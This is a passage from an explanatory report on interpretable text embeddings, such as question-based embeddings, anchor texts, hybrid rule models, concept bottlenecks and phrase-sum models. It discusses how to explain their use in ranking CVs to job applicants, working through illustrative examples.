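3. A regression that penalises extra features selected the useful questions, and a second regression predicted brain activity from the answers.

The predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the measured activity, which was 5% better than with BERT embeddings and 7% worse than with the best opaque model. For one listener, 29 questions did better than an older readable representation with 985 features. A person can read all 29, including "Does the sentence involve a description of a physical environment or setting?"

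QA-Emb did much worse at search. With 2,000 questions, it scored 0.45 on a scale where 1 means the right document always comes first, while the keyword method BM25 scored 0.77.

### Finding questions that separate texts

Questions written from a task description tend to be too general, so a great many texts get a "yes". *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang et al., 2024) presents CQG-MBQA, a system that writes questions by comparing groups of texts. An encoder sorts a large collection of texts into clusters. A language model then sees texts from one cluster alongside texts from neighbouring clusters and from elsewhere, and writes questions that only the first group should answer with "yes". For example, "Does it live in water?" doesn't separate whales and dolphins from other animals because sharks live in water too, and "Is it a mammal?" doesn't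 because deer are also mammals. The question "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" does separate them.

The language model then answers each question for a few new texts, which gives the question a score:

quality = share of "yes" inside the cluster − share of "yes" outside it.

A question that gets "yes" for four of five texts inside and one of five outside scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The system keeps the highest-scoring questions and drops near-duplicates, which left 9,614 questions.

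Sun and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4o-mini to answer 10,000 questions about 8.8 million passages would cost $244,551. Instead, they had the model answer each question for about 1,000 texts, then trained a small network per question to predict the answer from an ordinary embedding. This reduced the estimated cost to $41, and the predictions matched the model's answers 96% of the time.

### A hierarchy of questions

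To understand why two texts scored as similar, a person has to read the questions whose answer is "yes" for both. Sun and colleagues call the number of these questions the cognitive load. For pairs of sentences, it averaged 449 with their questions and 1,467 with questions written using the QA-Emb method.

Oda, Chuang and colleagues, in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, try to reduce it by arranging questions from general to specific:

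1. **Clustering.** They divide 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, then split each cluster into five, and repeat the split twice more. The four levels have 40, 200, 1,000 and 4,996 clusters.
2. **Question generation.** For every cluster, GPT-4o-mini writes ten questions by the contrastive method.
3. **Filtering.** When the embeddings of two questions have a cosine above 0.8, only the one with the higher quality score stays. This leaves 861 questions at the second level, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth.
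4. **Linking.** Each question gets a parent from the level above, namely the one that a "yes" to the detailed question most strongly implies according to a separate model.

A reader can then see the parents instead of the detailed questions, and several detailed questions often share one parent. Using more questions improved the embeddings but left more to read. Oda and colleagues consider the third level the best balance, because the fourth adds a lot of reading for a small gain. This is true for judging similarity, where the score falls only from 79.3 to 78.8 out of 100 at the third level. In search, which is closer to ranking CVs, it falls from 31.6 to 27.3.

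The parent questions are a post-hoc summary, since the score still comes from the answers to the detailed questions. In one example, the detailed question "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" has the parent "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" A CV that mentions mental health training could get a "yes" to the detailed question, and its reader would see the parent question about physical or anatomical concepts.

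The load also leaves out part of the score. For yes/no embeddings,

cosine = shared "yes" answers / √(the CV's "yes" answers × the advert's).

If the CV and the advert each have four questions answered yes, and two of those are shared, the cosine is 2/√(4 × 4) = 0.50. If the CV also covers unrelated jobs and has nine questions answered yes, the cosine drops to 2/√(9 × 4) = 0.33. The shared questions are the same in both cases, so the applicant can't learn from a list of them why the score fell.

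### Where the answers come from

The hierarchical system, like CQG-MBQA, computes every answer from an opaque embedding. For each question, a small network reduces the text's 1,024-number embedding to eight numbers and then to a probability of "yes". People can read the questions and answers that make up the new embedding, but they can't interpret the embedding used to produce those answers. If the encoder handles negation badly, an applicant who writes in their CV that they have no licence may still get a "yes" to "Does the applicant hold a licence?"

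Oda and colleagues train each small network, in effect a probe with 8,209 adjustable weights, on answers for 100 texts. The embeddings performed best when a probability above 0.3 counted as "yes". At that cut-off, an explanation can include a "yes" even when the network gave "no" a higher probability. Oda and colleagues warn that a low cut-off may produce answers that people would dispute.

Even so, this is an improvement on an ordinary coordinate, because an applicant can check "no electrical licence" against the CV and see that it is wrong without knowing how the network reached it.

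An employer with a short list of questions can also have a language model read each CV and answer them, without using an embedding. At the prices Sun and colleagues used, answering 30 questions about each of 200 CVs would cost well under a dollar. The language model is opaque too, but it reads the whole text, and the employer can ask it to quote the passage each answer is based on.

### Anchor texts

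Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, replace questions with example texts, called anchors. Each number in the new embedding is the cosine similarity between the text t and one anchor:

sⱼ = cos(anchor j, t).

The method covers many subjects with few anchors by repeatedly adding the text farthest from those already chosen. Between 200 and 500 anchors are enough, because a cosine similarity carries more information than a yes-or-no answer.

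Each dimension of LDIR has a fixed meaning, unlike the encoder's own coordinates, because rotating the encoder's embedding space leaves every cosine unchanged. But that meaning is only "close to this anchor text", and the closeness may come from subject, style or length. A paper title about recognising names in text scored 0.76 against an anchor on the same subject, and still scored 0.36 against one about antenna design. Wang and colleagues accept that LDIR gives up some interpretability, because relatedness is less explicit than an answer to a question.

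They also suggest that providers could protect privacy by releasing these numbers instead of raw embeddings, but they didn't test this. Anyone who knows the anchors and can run the encoder could still guess a text, compute its numbers and compare them with the released ones.

### Word senses

S3BERT, described earlier, gives blocks of an embedding fixed meanings through training. Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025), in *iBERT*, change how the encoder combines words. Every token has eight "sense vectors", which are the same wherever it appears. The surrounding text determines only how much weight each one gets. With mean pooling, the embedding is

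c = Σⱼ Σₗ wⱼₗ sₗ(xⱼ),

where sₗ(xⱼ) is sense l of token j and wⱼₗ is its average weight. The dot product with an advert therefore splits into one share per word and sense. In an ordinary encoder such a split is misleading, because the final vector for "lighting" has absorbed other words. Here the vector belongs to "lighting" alone, though an opaque network still sets its weight.

Anand and colleagues trained iBERT on writing style and then looked for what each sense had learned. One sense responded most to misspellings and missing capitals, and another to humour, sarcasm and metaphor. Removing the first brought texts with opposite versions of its styles 66% closer together and barely affected other styles. Removing the sense linked to certainty and words such as "the" brought texts with opposite versions of its styles only 7% closer, so the evidence for that label is weak. The architecture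 separates the senses, but their names are assigned afterwards and need testing, as a sparse autoencoder's labels do.

An employer could use such an encoder to check whether spelling affects a ranking by removing that sense and ranking the CVs again. Anand and colleagues tested style and authorship, mostly on short texts, but did not test rankings of people.

### What readability costs

The table combines results from Oda and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues on the same tests. "Similarity" is the rank correlation with human ratings, and "search" measures how well relevant documents fill the top ten results. Both are out of 100.

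| Embedding | Numbers per text | Similarity | Search | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 | 24.0 | Which words two texts share |
| QA-Emb questions, predicted answers | 10,654 | 65.2 | 17.2 | Each answer, against the text |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.6 | 30.0 | Each answer, against the text |
| Hierarchical questions, third level | 3,462 | 78.8 | 27.3 | Each answer, against the text |
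| LDIR | 500 | 82.8 | 46.7 | The anchors, but not why a text is close to them |
| AnglE, the opaque encoder behind this version of LDIR | 1,024 | 85.9 | 56.2 | Nothing directly |

Embeddings built from yes/no questions come fairly close to opaque embeddings at judging similarity but fall far behind in search. BM25, a keyword search method that is also readable, scores 43.2 in search, higher than any of the question sets. An employer that replaced its encoder with one of these general question sets would probably rank CVs worse than keyword search would.

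This doesn't refute Rudin, who means features that experts build for one problem and refine as they work. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed faults in the data, and correcting those faults helped far more than switching algorithms. The 29 questions about brain activity also suggest that a short list can work when it suits the task. None of these studies tested questions written for recruitment.

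### A CV described by five questions

Suppose the employer scores applicants for the street lighting job on five questions. Each "yes" adds its weight to the score, and the applicant in 20th place has 4.0 points. The numbers are invented.

| Question | Weight | System's answer | Points | Correct answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the CV mention work on street or public lighting? | 3.0 | Yes | 3.0 | Yes | 3.0 |
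| Does it mention maintenance or repair? | 2.0 | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Does it list an electrical licence? | 2.5 | No | 0 | Yes | 2.5 |
| Does it list a driving licence? | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Does it show a gap in employment of over a year? | −1.5 | Yes | −1.5 | Yes | −1.5 |
| Total | | | 2.5 | | 5.0 |

The applicant compares the answers with the CV and finds the mistake in the third row. It lowered the score by exactly 2.5 points, enough to keep the applicant off the shortlist. This explanation needs no attribution method, because the score is calculated directly from the points.

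If a network predicted the answers from an embedding, the employer can trace the error one step further and might find in the network's log a probability of 0.41, below the cut-off of 0.5. The employer still wouldn't know why the embedding led to 0.41, though embeddings can underweight short, exact terms such as a licence code. The same fault may have affected other applicants, so the employer has to correct their answers too before it knows where 5.0 points would rank.

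The "No" in the second row is correct, because the CV doesn't mention repair work. If the applicant did such work, the remedy is to add it to the CV, which would raise the score from 2.5 to 4.5 even if the licence error weren't corrected. The table also shows everyone that the employer deducts points for employment gaps, a practice the employer may have to defend.

### Prediction and measurement

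Social scientists use embeddings to measure things such as stereotypes or the novelty of a research paper. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) argues that embeddings which predict well can be poor measuring instruments, because developers mostly judge them by prediction and search. A measuring instrument should respond to meaning and little else, and researchers should be able to trace its results back to words. Current encoders also respond to capital letters, punctuation and how common a word is. Plisiecki therefore still sees a use for older embeddings with one vector per word, even though they merge a word's different senses.

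Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, criticise the habit of computing a cosine and renaming it after a social concept. Suppose a company measures "leadership" by the cosine between an applicant's CV and that of an admired manager. Split each embedding into a leadership part l and a part z for everything else, such as occupation and style. Then

cosine = (l₁ · l₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖),

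where e₁ and e₂ are the full embeddings. If the leadership parts have length 1 and point in opposite directions, while the other parts are identical with length 3, the cosine is (−1 + 9) / 10 = 0.8. The company would report strong leadership for someone who is the manager's opposite in that respect.

Li and colleagues recommend defining the concept first, then checking the score on texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline for that concept. They also propose rewriting each text to remove the concept while keeping the subject, and subtracting the rewritten version's score from the original's. Readable questions need such checks too, because the answer to "Does the applicant show leadership?" may in practice depend on whether the CV contains the word "manager".

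### How readable features fail

If each answer is right 96% of the time and errors are independent, 71% of applicants will have at least one error among 30 answers. Typing errors on the COMPAS form add up in much the same way. With 9,614 questions, the average text would have about 385 errors. A single error can decide an applicant's result, whereas in research on brain activity such errors mostly average out. There, a version of QA-Emb that needs less computation disagreed with the original on 11.5% of answers and predicted almost as well.

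Some errors come from the question. Benara and colleagues tested language models on 54 classification tasks, and the models did worst on "Is the input about math research?" The texts whose correct answer was "no" came from other quantitative fields, and the models answered "yes" to most of them. Newer models may do better, but the example shows that even a clear question can be hard to answer for borderline texts.

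Vague questions are worse, because nobody can show that an answer is wrong. One example from CQG-MBQA is "Is there an emphasis on the importance of variables?" An employer can have two people answer each question for 100 CVs and drop the questions on which they often disagree.

An embedding with too many questions is readable only in principle. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle about seven items at once, and a load of 449 is far beyond that. The load is only a count, though, and neither Sun and colleagues nor Oda and colleagues tested whether people understood a decision better with fewer questions.

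A question can also stand in for a protected trait. Employment gaps are more common among people who have cared for children or been ill, so the fifth question may put women and disabled applicants at a disadvantage without mentioning either. Readable features at least expose such criteria. Madsen and colleagues (2024) cite a screening system that rejected applicants for a clerk's job if they didn't mention floor-buffing, a way of cleaning floors. Anyone would notice that criterion in a list of questions. Combinations of answers that reveal a protected trait are harder to spot, so the employer should also test whether a simple model can predict gender from all the answers, and compare selection rates with and without the suspect questions.

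Bias can also enter through the answers, even when the question is harmless. If a network predicts the answers from an embedding of the full CV, the applicant's name can influence whether the network outputs "yes" for "Does the CV describe supervising others?". The employer can check for this by swapping names and counting how many answers change, using the same control edits as in the test of a ranking.

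## Combining readable features with an opaque embedding

General sets of yes/no questions work badly for search. The encoders behind them work well, but their results come without reasons. An employer could combine the two, using readable features to predict as much as they can and the embedding to predict the rest. In published classification experiments, such combinations have come within a few points of opaque models and sometimes matched them. None of those experiments ranked CVs, though, and it is hard to determine how much of a combined prediction the readable features explain.

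### Letting rules decide the clear cases

The simplest mixture divides the people and not the prediction. Readable rules decide every case they apply to, and an opaque model decides the others. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, built a system called Hybrid Rule Sets that works in this order:

1. If a case satisfies any of the "yes" rules, the answer is yes.
2. Otherwise, if it satisfies any of the "no" rules, the answer is no.
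3. Otherwise, the opaque model decides.

Coverage is the share of cases that the rules decide alone. Training starts with a finished opaque model and searches for the rules that minimise

error rate + α₁ × (number of conditions in the rules) − α₂ × coverage,

where the error rate is that of the whole system, and α₁ and α₂ are settings that favour short rules and high coverage.

The search involves chance, and Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) found in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* that the same settings could give very different coverage from one run to the next. Their method, HybridCORELS, lets the developer set a minimum coverage on the training data and looks for the best short list of rules that meets it. It can fit the rules after the opaque model, so that they correct some of its errors, or before it, so that the opaque model can specialise in the cases the rules don't cover.

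| Method | What it predicted | Coverage | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Rule Sets | Income above $50,000 | 71.6% | 85.0% |
| Hybrid Rule Sets | Juvenile delinquency | 80.0% | 90.6% |
| Hybrid Rule Sets | Whether a Yelp review is useful | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| Hybrid Rule Sets | Employment | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| HybridCORELS, rules fitted last | Employment | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, rules fitted first | Employment | 70.1% | 74.0% |
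| HybridCORELS, rules fitted first | Reoffending within two years | 42.7% | 68.1% |

The opaque models in the first two rows scored 85.6% and 90.4% on their own, so adding the rules reduced accuracy very little. Ferry and colleagues likewise reached about 70% coverage without losing accuracy when predicting employment and income. For predicting reoffending, a random forest with three rules placed in front of it did better than the forest alone.

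These results come mostly from tables of facts about people. The Yelp reviews are the data most like a CV, and the method did poorly on them. Half the reviews were useful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One rule calls a review useful if it contains "age" but not "worth". That condition is easy to check, but it is hard to see why it should matter. The opaque models in these tests also used tables or word counts, so the results don't show how well rules would combine with an embedding.

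Readable rules can be objectionable, too. One of the employment rules predicts that older women have no job. An employer could at least see such a rule in its own system and remove it. In the income model, both rules predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income comes from the opaque model. In a hiring system, the rules could similarly explain many rejections but no invitations.

### What the other 380 applicants are owed

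In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people apply for lighting jobs. Rules reject 560 who lack a required licence and accept 60 who have the licence and five years of street lighting work. A classifier that uses embeddings decides the remaining 380 cases. Recruiters then check every decision and agree with 589 of the 620 made by the rules (95%) and 266 of the 380 made by the classifier (70%).

The employer can truthfully report 62% coverage and 85.5% accuracy. But the 380 applicants who get no readable reason also face a 30% error rate, six times that of the others. These numbers are invented, but a similar gap is likely whenever rules handle the easy cases. Giving uncovered cases extra weight when training the opaque model can narrow the gap a little. In Ferry and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy on those cases by up to 2.27 percentage points.

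Coverage can also differ between groups. If 600 men and 400 women apply, and the rules decide 420 of the men's applications and 200 of the women's, then 70% of the men get a readable reason but only 50% of the women do. The employer should report coverage and accuracy for each group and each route.

The GDPR's right to an explanation, where it applies, belongs to each applicant, so 62% coverage doesn't satisfy it for the 380 applicants whom no rule covers. The employer should tell them that no rule decided their case, and give them the score, the cut-off and a tested change to their CV. The most useful change may be one that brings the CV under a "yes" rule, such as adding a licence the applicant forgot to list. Wang and Lin suggest a post-hoc explanation method for uncovered cases. Ferry and colleagues suggest that a committee of experts could check the opaque decisions, which would take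 63 hours here at ten minutes per CV.

An employer can raise coverage without changing any decision. Suppose 100 of the 380 people have CVs that show no driving licence, and the classifier already rejects them all. Adding a rule that rejects them raises coverage to 72%. Ferry and colleagues illustrate this with four hybrid models that give identical answers but use the rules for different cases. The higher coverage still helps those 100 people, because they now have an exact reason that they can check and dispute. Coverage doesn't measure whether that reason is a good one.

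### Adding the embedding to a readable score

Rules explain a decision completely or not at all. An additive model gives everybody a partial explanation:

score = b + β₁r₁ + … + βₘrₘ + f(embedding),

where r₁ to rₘ are readable features, the β's are their weights, b is a constant and f is an opaque function.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much models of this general kind depend on their opaque part. They replace the opaque value with one that is the same for everyone, such as its average, and count how many decisions stay the same. If 60% of 1,000 decisions stay the same, the formula they use gives a 95% margin of about 4.3 percentage points either way, although their example gives two points.

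Debot and Marra's experiments used images. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the opaque part, even in a task where the readable features were enough. They then added a penalty for any difference between the predictions made with and without the opaque part. Two linear models that judged whether a face looked young were almost equally accurate, at 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of the largest weights in the model trained without the penalty belonged to unnamed neurons, while the large weights in the other model belonged to features such as grey hair.

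### Why "80% explained" can mean nothing

Those two models differed slightly in what they predicted. The same ambiguity arises even when two models give every applicant exactly the same score.

Let c be a readable feature, the applicant's maintenance experience, and let e be a number that the opaque part produces from the embedding. The CV mentions the maintenance work, so e reflects it as well: e = c + u, where u is everything else. Then

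c + e = c + (c + u) = 2c + u.

One developer might write the score in the first form and another in the last. For an applicant with c = 1 and u = 0.5, the score is 2.5 either way, but the readable share differs between the two forms.

| How the developer writes the score | Readable part | Opaque part | Readable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + (2c + u) | 0 | 2.5 | 0% |
| c + e | 1 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 2c + u | 2 | 0.5 | 80% |
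| 2.5c + (u − 0.5c) | 2.5 | 0 | 100% |

If the embedding contains enough information to recover c, f can produce any of these opaque parts, and all four versions fit the data equally well. Which version training produces then depends on something other than the data, often a penalty on large weights. Suppose the embedding holds c and u as separate coordinates and the developer adds a small penalty on the sum of squared weights. Training will split the total weight of 2 on c evenly between the readable feature and its copy in the embedding, which gives a readable share of 40%. If the developer records the same feature as 0 or 2 instead of 0 or 1, the share rises to 64%, although no applicant's score changes.

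Replacing the opaque part with its average doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the cut-off is 2, and the average applicant has c = 0.7 and u = 0.1, so the average e is 0.8. Replacing e with its average in the second row gives 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, a rejection, so under that description of the model the opaque part determined the decision. Replacing u with its average in the third row gives 2 + 0.1 = 2.1, an acceptance, so under that description the opaque part made no difference to the decision.

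A share can also be below 0% or above 100%. If the readable part adds 3 points and the opaque part subtracts 1, the readable part makes up 150% of the total.

### Choosing which part to fit first

A developer can make the split definite by fitting the two parts in a fixed order. Developers usually fit the readable features first, then train the opaque part on whatever those features leave unexplained. This order assumes that any predictive power the readable features share with the embedding should be attributed to the readable features.

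That assumption can mislead an applicant. Suppose recruiters' past ratings equal c + t, where t is the tone of the writing, and people with more maintenance experience happened to write in a tone that recruiters liked, so that t was on average 0.5c. Fitting c first gives it a weight of 1.5. The opaque part then learns the remainder, t − 0.5c, and the full model is

1.5c + (t − 0.5c) = c + t.

Adding one unit of experience to the CV without changing its tone raises the score by only 1 point, because the readable part rises by 1.5 and the opaque part falls by 0.5. An applicant who reads the weight on experience will expect the full 1.5 points.

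Another approach is to remove the readable features from the embedding. The developer predicts each coordinate of the embedding from the readable features and keeps only the prediction errors. If the prediction is linear, these errors are uncorrelated with the readable features in the training data, so the opaque part can no longer contain a simple copy of them. In ordinary linear regression, this approach gives the readable features exactly the same weights as fitting them first, so maintenance would still get a weight of 1.5. The approach also assumes that the link between the features and the embedding is linear and will hold for new applicants.

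Making the opaque part fully independent of the readable features is stricter, and it can reduce accuracy. A driving licence might matter only for applicants who live far from the depot. A sum of separate terms for each feature can't express that, so the opaque part of a mixed model often captures such combinations. Debot and Marra warn that forcing independence substantially reduces accuracy in models that need the opaque part to do this. An employer should therefore add the combinations it knows about as readable features.

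The developer can also fit the embedding first and credit the readable features only with what they add. Suppose the readable features alone account for 30% of the variation in recruiters' ratings, the embedding alone for 50%, and both together for 55%. If the readable features are fitted first, they get 30 of the 55 points, or 55% of the explained variation. If the embedding is fitted first, they get 5 of the 55, or 9%. An auditor should ask for both figures. A wide gap means much of the predictive information is in both parts, and no calculation on the same data can determine which part it belongs to.

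The effect of a real edit doesn't depend on any of these choices. If adding two years of repair work raises the score from 2.3 to 2.9, it does so however the developer divides up the model.

### Concept scores that carry hidden information

A developer can instead try to exclude any opaque part. A concept bottleneck model scores a text on a set of concepts and bases its decision only on those scores. Embeddings made of answers to yes/no questions are bottlenecks of this kind.

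In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) attach a bottleneck to existing language models without choosing the concepts beforehand. Small added networks compute concept scores from several layers of the model, and a language model names the concepts after training. On toxic comments, the bottleneck had an F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.708, compared with 0.716 for an ordinary fine-tuned encoder. The drop was larger for recognising fine-grained emotions.

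Ranjbar and colleagues tested whether the concepts mattered by removing the ones that most supported each correct toxic label. The predicted probability fell by 0.347 on average, compared with 0.003 when they removed the same number of random concepts. This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because only about 22 concepts were noticeably active in a typical comment, so random removal would mostly have hit inactive ones. The test also doesn't measure whether the concepts' names are accurate, and they found some of the names too broad or misleading.

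A more basic problem is leakage, in which a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

Fractional concept scores can easily leak other information, such as a person's sex. Suppose a model's score for "holds an electrical licence" is 0.92 for men with the licence and 0.88 for women with it. Both scores look like a confident yes. But if the classifier multiplies the score by 50, the men get two more points than the women, and the explanation gives the licence as the reason. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that one can't read a leaking score as the probability that the concept is present. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1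 removes the difference in this example. Yes/no concepts also leak, though less, because the pattern of many answers can still carry other information.

Using more concepts can make leakage worse. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves for image embeddings that even random concepts keep the classes separable once there are roughly as many concepts as dimensions. This happens because 1,024 scores along different random directions are enough to reconstruct a 1,024-number embedding. A bottleneck with a thousand named concepts could therefore be as accurate as the original embedding even if every name were wrong.

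One warning sign is a model that does better than its concepts should allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0).

Suppose the correct answers to 30 questions could predict invitations with at most 78% accuracy, and a model using its own predicted answers reaches 84%. The extra six points must come from information other than the correct answers, which is called leakage. Nobody knows the maximum accuracy exactly, so a small surplus is weak evidence of leakage. A surplus of zero doesn't rule it out, because errors in the predicted answers may have cancelled out its benefit.

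*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* proposes a more practical test, which an employer could adapt as follows:

1. People record the correct answer to every question for several hundred CVs.
2. The employer sorts the questions by how strongly the correct answers relate to invitations, and starts with the least related.
3. It trains one simple classifier on the correct answers to those questions and another on the system's scores for them.
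4. If the system's scores predict invitations much better, they contain something the questions don't ask about.

Leakage also undermines corrections. If an applicant proves that the licence score should be 1 instead of 0.2, correcting it also erases any other information the 0.2 encoded, so the model may become less accurate for that applicant. Developers can reduce leakage through training, but in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), an added penalty only lowered measured leakage from 0.208 to 0.145. It also lowered the error in the concept scores from 0.220 to 0.107.

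A stricter solution is to pass on concepts as words instead of scores. According to *Chat-CBM* (2025), this prevents leakage but limits what the model can represent if the set of concepts is incomplete. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes some fixes that instead add unnamed concepts or a separate opaque channel, so that the named scores no longer have to carry the missing information. That brings back the additive model, which is probably the better choice for decisions about people because an opaque part that the employer declares is easier to measure and challenge than one hidden under the label "electrical licence".

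The labels used in training can be wrong too. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods use concept labels from large language models without measuring how uncertain those labels are, and proposes accounting for that uncertainty in training.

### Adding up phrases

Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, found a way to use embeddings and still get a sum that people can read. They first called the method *Emb-GAM* and later renamed it Aug-GAM. It works as follows:

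1. Split the text into phrases of one, two or more words.
2. Run each phrase through the encoder separately, which gives a vector φ(phrase).
3. Add up the vectors of all the phrases in the text.
4. Train a linear classifier with weights w on these sums.

The score is then

b + w · φ(phrase 1) + w · φ(phrase 2) + …,

so each phrase contributes a fixed number of points, w · φ(phrase), wherever it appears. The developer can calculate these numbers once, store them in a dictionary and make predictions without the encoder. Rotating the embedding space doesn't change them.

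Because the encoder never sees more than one phrase at a time, a reader can calculate the effect of an edit by addition. Suppose a text consists of "no electrical licence", with these invented points:

| Phrase | Points |
|---|---|
| "no" | −0.1 |
| "electrical" | 0.2 |
| "licence" | 0.5 |
| "no electrical" | −0.1 |
| "electrical licence" | 0.6 |
| "no electrical licence" | −1.4 |
| Total | −0.3 |

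Deleting "no" removes three of the phrases and leaves 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.3. The method handles this negation because it fits inside one phrase. It would miss the negation in a form with a question about a licence on one line and the answer "none" several lines below.

The table gives the percentage of texts that each method classified correctly.

| Method | Financial news | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Film reviews (SST2) | Emotions in tweets |
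|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| Emb-GAM | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

Emb-GAM performs much better than phrase counts on three of the four tasks, but four to six points worse than the opaque model. Unlike phrase counts, it can score phrases that never occurred in training. In a version trained on one- and two-word phrases, the scores for three-word phrases had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings of their tone.

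Singh and colleagues also tried routing, using Emb-GAM's answer when its confidence was high and BERT's otherwise. When Emb-GAM handled half of the texts, accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point on average. Of the published results described here, this comes closest to keeping an encoder's accuracy while explaining some decisions completely, but Emb-GAM does not explain the decisions for the other half of the texts.

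The sum doesn't show why a phrase has its points. If "public lighting" is worth 0.4 and "street lighting" 0.7, the difference comes from phrase vectors that nobody can read. But an applicant can see the difference, and the employer has to justify it. Length is another obstacle, since a 1,000-word CV contains 2,997 phrases of up to three words, and the employer would have to add up their points by section. Singh and colleagues tested the method on classifying texts and predicting brain activity, not on comparing two texts, so it isn't known how well it would match CVs to adverts.

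### Weights for each source

Some systems combine a person's text with other data, such as their contacts. Ren, Xiao and Sun (2024), in *Do We Trust What They Say or What They Do?*, built a system called CAMUE that reports how much each source counted for each person. It represents a Twitter user by

(α + λ) × network vector + (β + λ) × text vector.

A small neural network sets α and β for each user so that they add up to 1, and the constant λ prevents the system from depending too much on one source. Ren and colleagues used CAMUE to predict whether users were Democrats or Republicans and, separately, whether accounts were bots.

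| Data and method | Party, accuracy | Bot, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 86.2% | 73.1% |
| Network only | 95.3% | 73.5% |
| Both, ordinary combination | 95.9% | 79.1% |
| Both, with CAMUE's weights | 96.1% | 78.2% |

The weights therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. In the party data, the network received more weight than the text for 73.5% of users. The weights can also correct mistakes. Ryan Costello, a former Republican congressman, had liked many posts by a Democrat, and the ordinary combination classified him as a Democrat. CAMUE gave more weight to his text, which correctly indicated that he was a Republican.

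CAMUE predicted that Taylor Swift was a Republican, although she had written in 2020 that she would vote against Donald Trump. Ren and colleagues think the error came from her network, because 67% of her followers in the data were classified as Republicans. A weight would show her which source the system had relied on, but not that her followers were the problem, and people can't choose who follows them.

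A source's contribution depends on its vector as well as its weight. Suppose the network has a weight of 0.7 and the text 0.3, ignoring λ. If the network vector would add 0.2 points to the classifier's score at full weight and the text vector 1.0, the network adds 0.14 points and the text 0.30, so the text has more influence despite its smaller weight. Because of λ, a source with a reported weight of 0 can still affect the result.

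Source weights are most useful for showing that a system used a source at all. An applicant who learns that an employer's score depended mainly on their online contacts has grounds to object without knowing anything else about the model. The employer can make this explanation more reliable by removing each source in turn and reporting how the score changed.

### Telling an affected person about the opaque part

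None of these experiments tested how to describe an opaque part to the person it affected. The procedure below is an inference from their results and from the legal duty to explain what the system actually did. It supplements what any explanation of a score should contain, such as a tested edit to the CV.

1. **State the route.** If a rule decided, quote it. If the opaque model decided, say that no rule applied.
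2. **List the readable features**, with the system's answer and the points for each, so that the person can correct mistakes.
3. **Give the opaque part in points**, compared with the average applicant, next to the total and the cut-off. Leave out percentages.
4. **Check whether the opaque part could have decided the result.** Set it to its average under both orders of fitting. If the decision changes under either, treat the opaque part as decisive.
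5. **Have a person review the case** whenever the opaque part may have been decisive, before the decision takes effect.

Suppose the lighting applicant scores 2.3 and the cut-off is 2.6. With the readable features fitted first, they give 2.9 points and the opaque part takes away 0.6. With the embedding fitted first, the figures are 2.5 and −0.2. An average opaque part would have meant an invitation in the first case and a rejection in the second, so the employer can't honestly attribute the rejection to the readable features alone. It could write:

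"Your score was 2.3 and the cut-off was 2.6. The attached list shows what we credited you for. Part of your score, which we cannot put into words, lowered the total and may be why you did not get an interview. When we added the repair work you told us about, your score rose to 2.9. A recruiter will now read your full CV and decide again."
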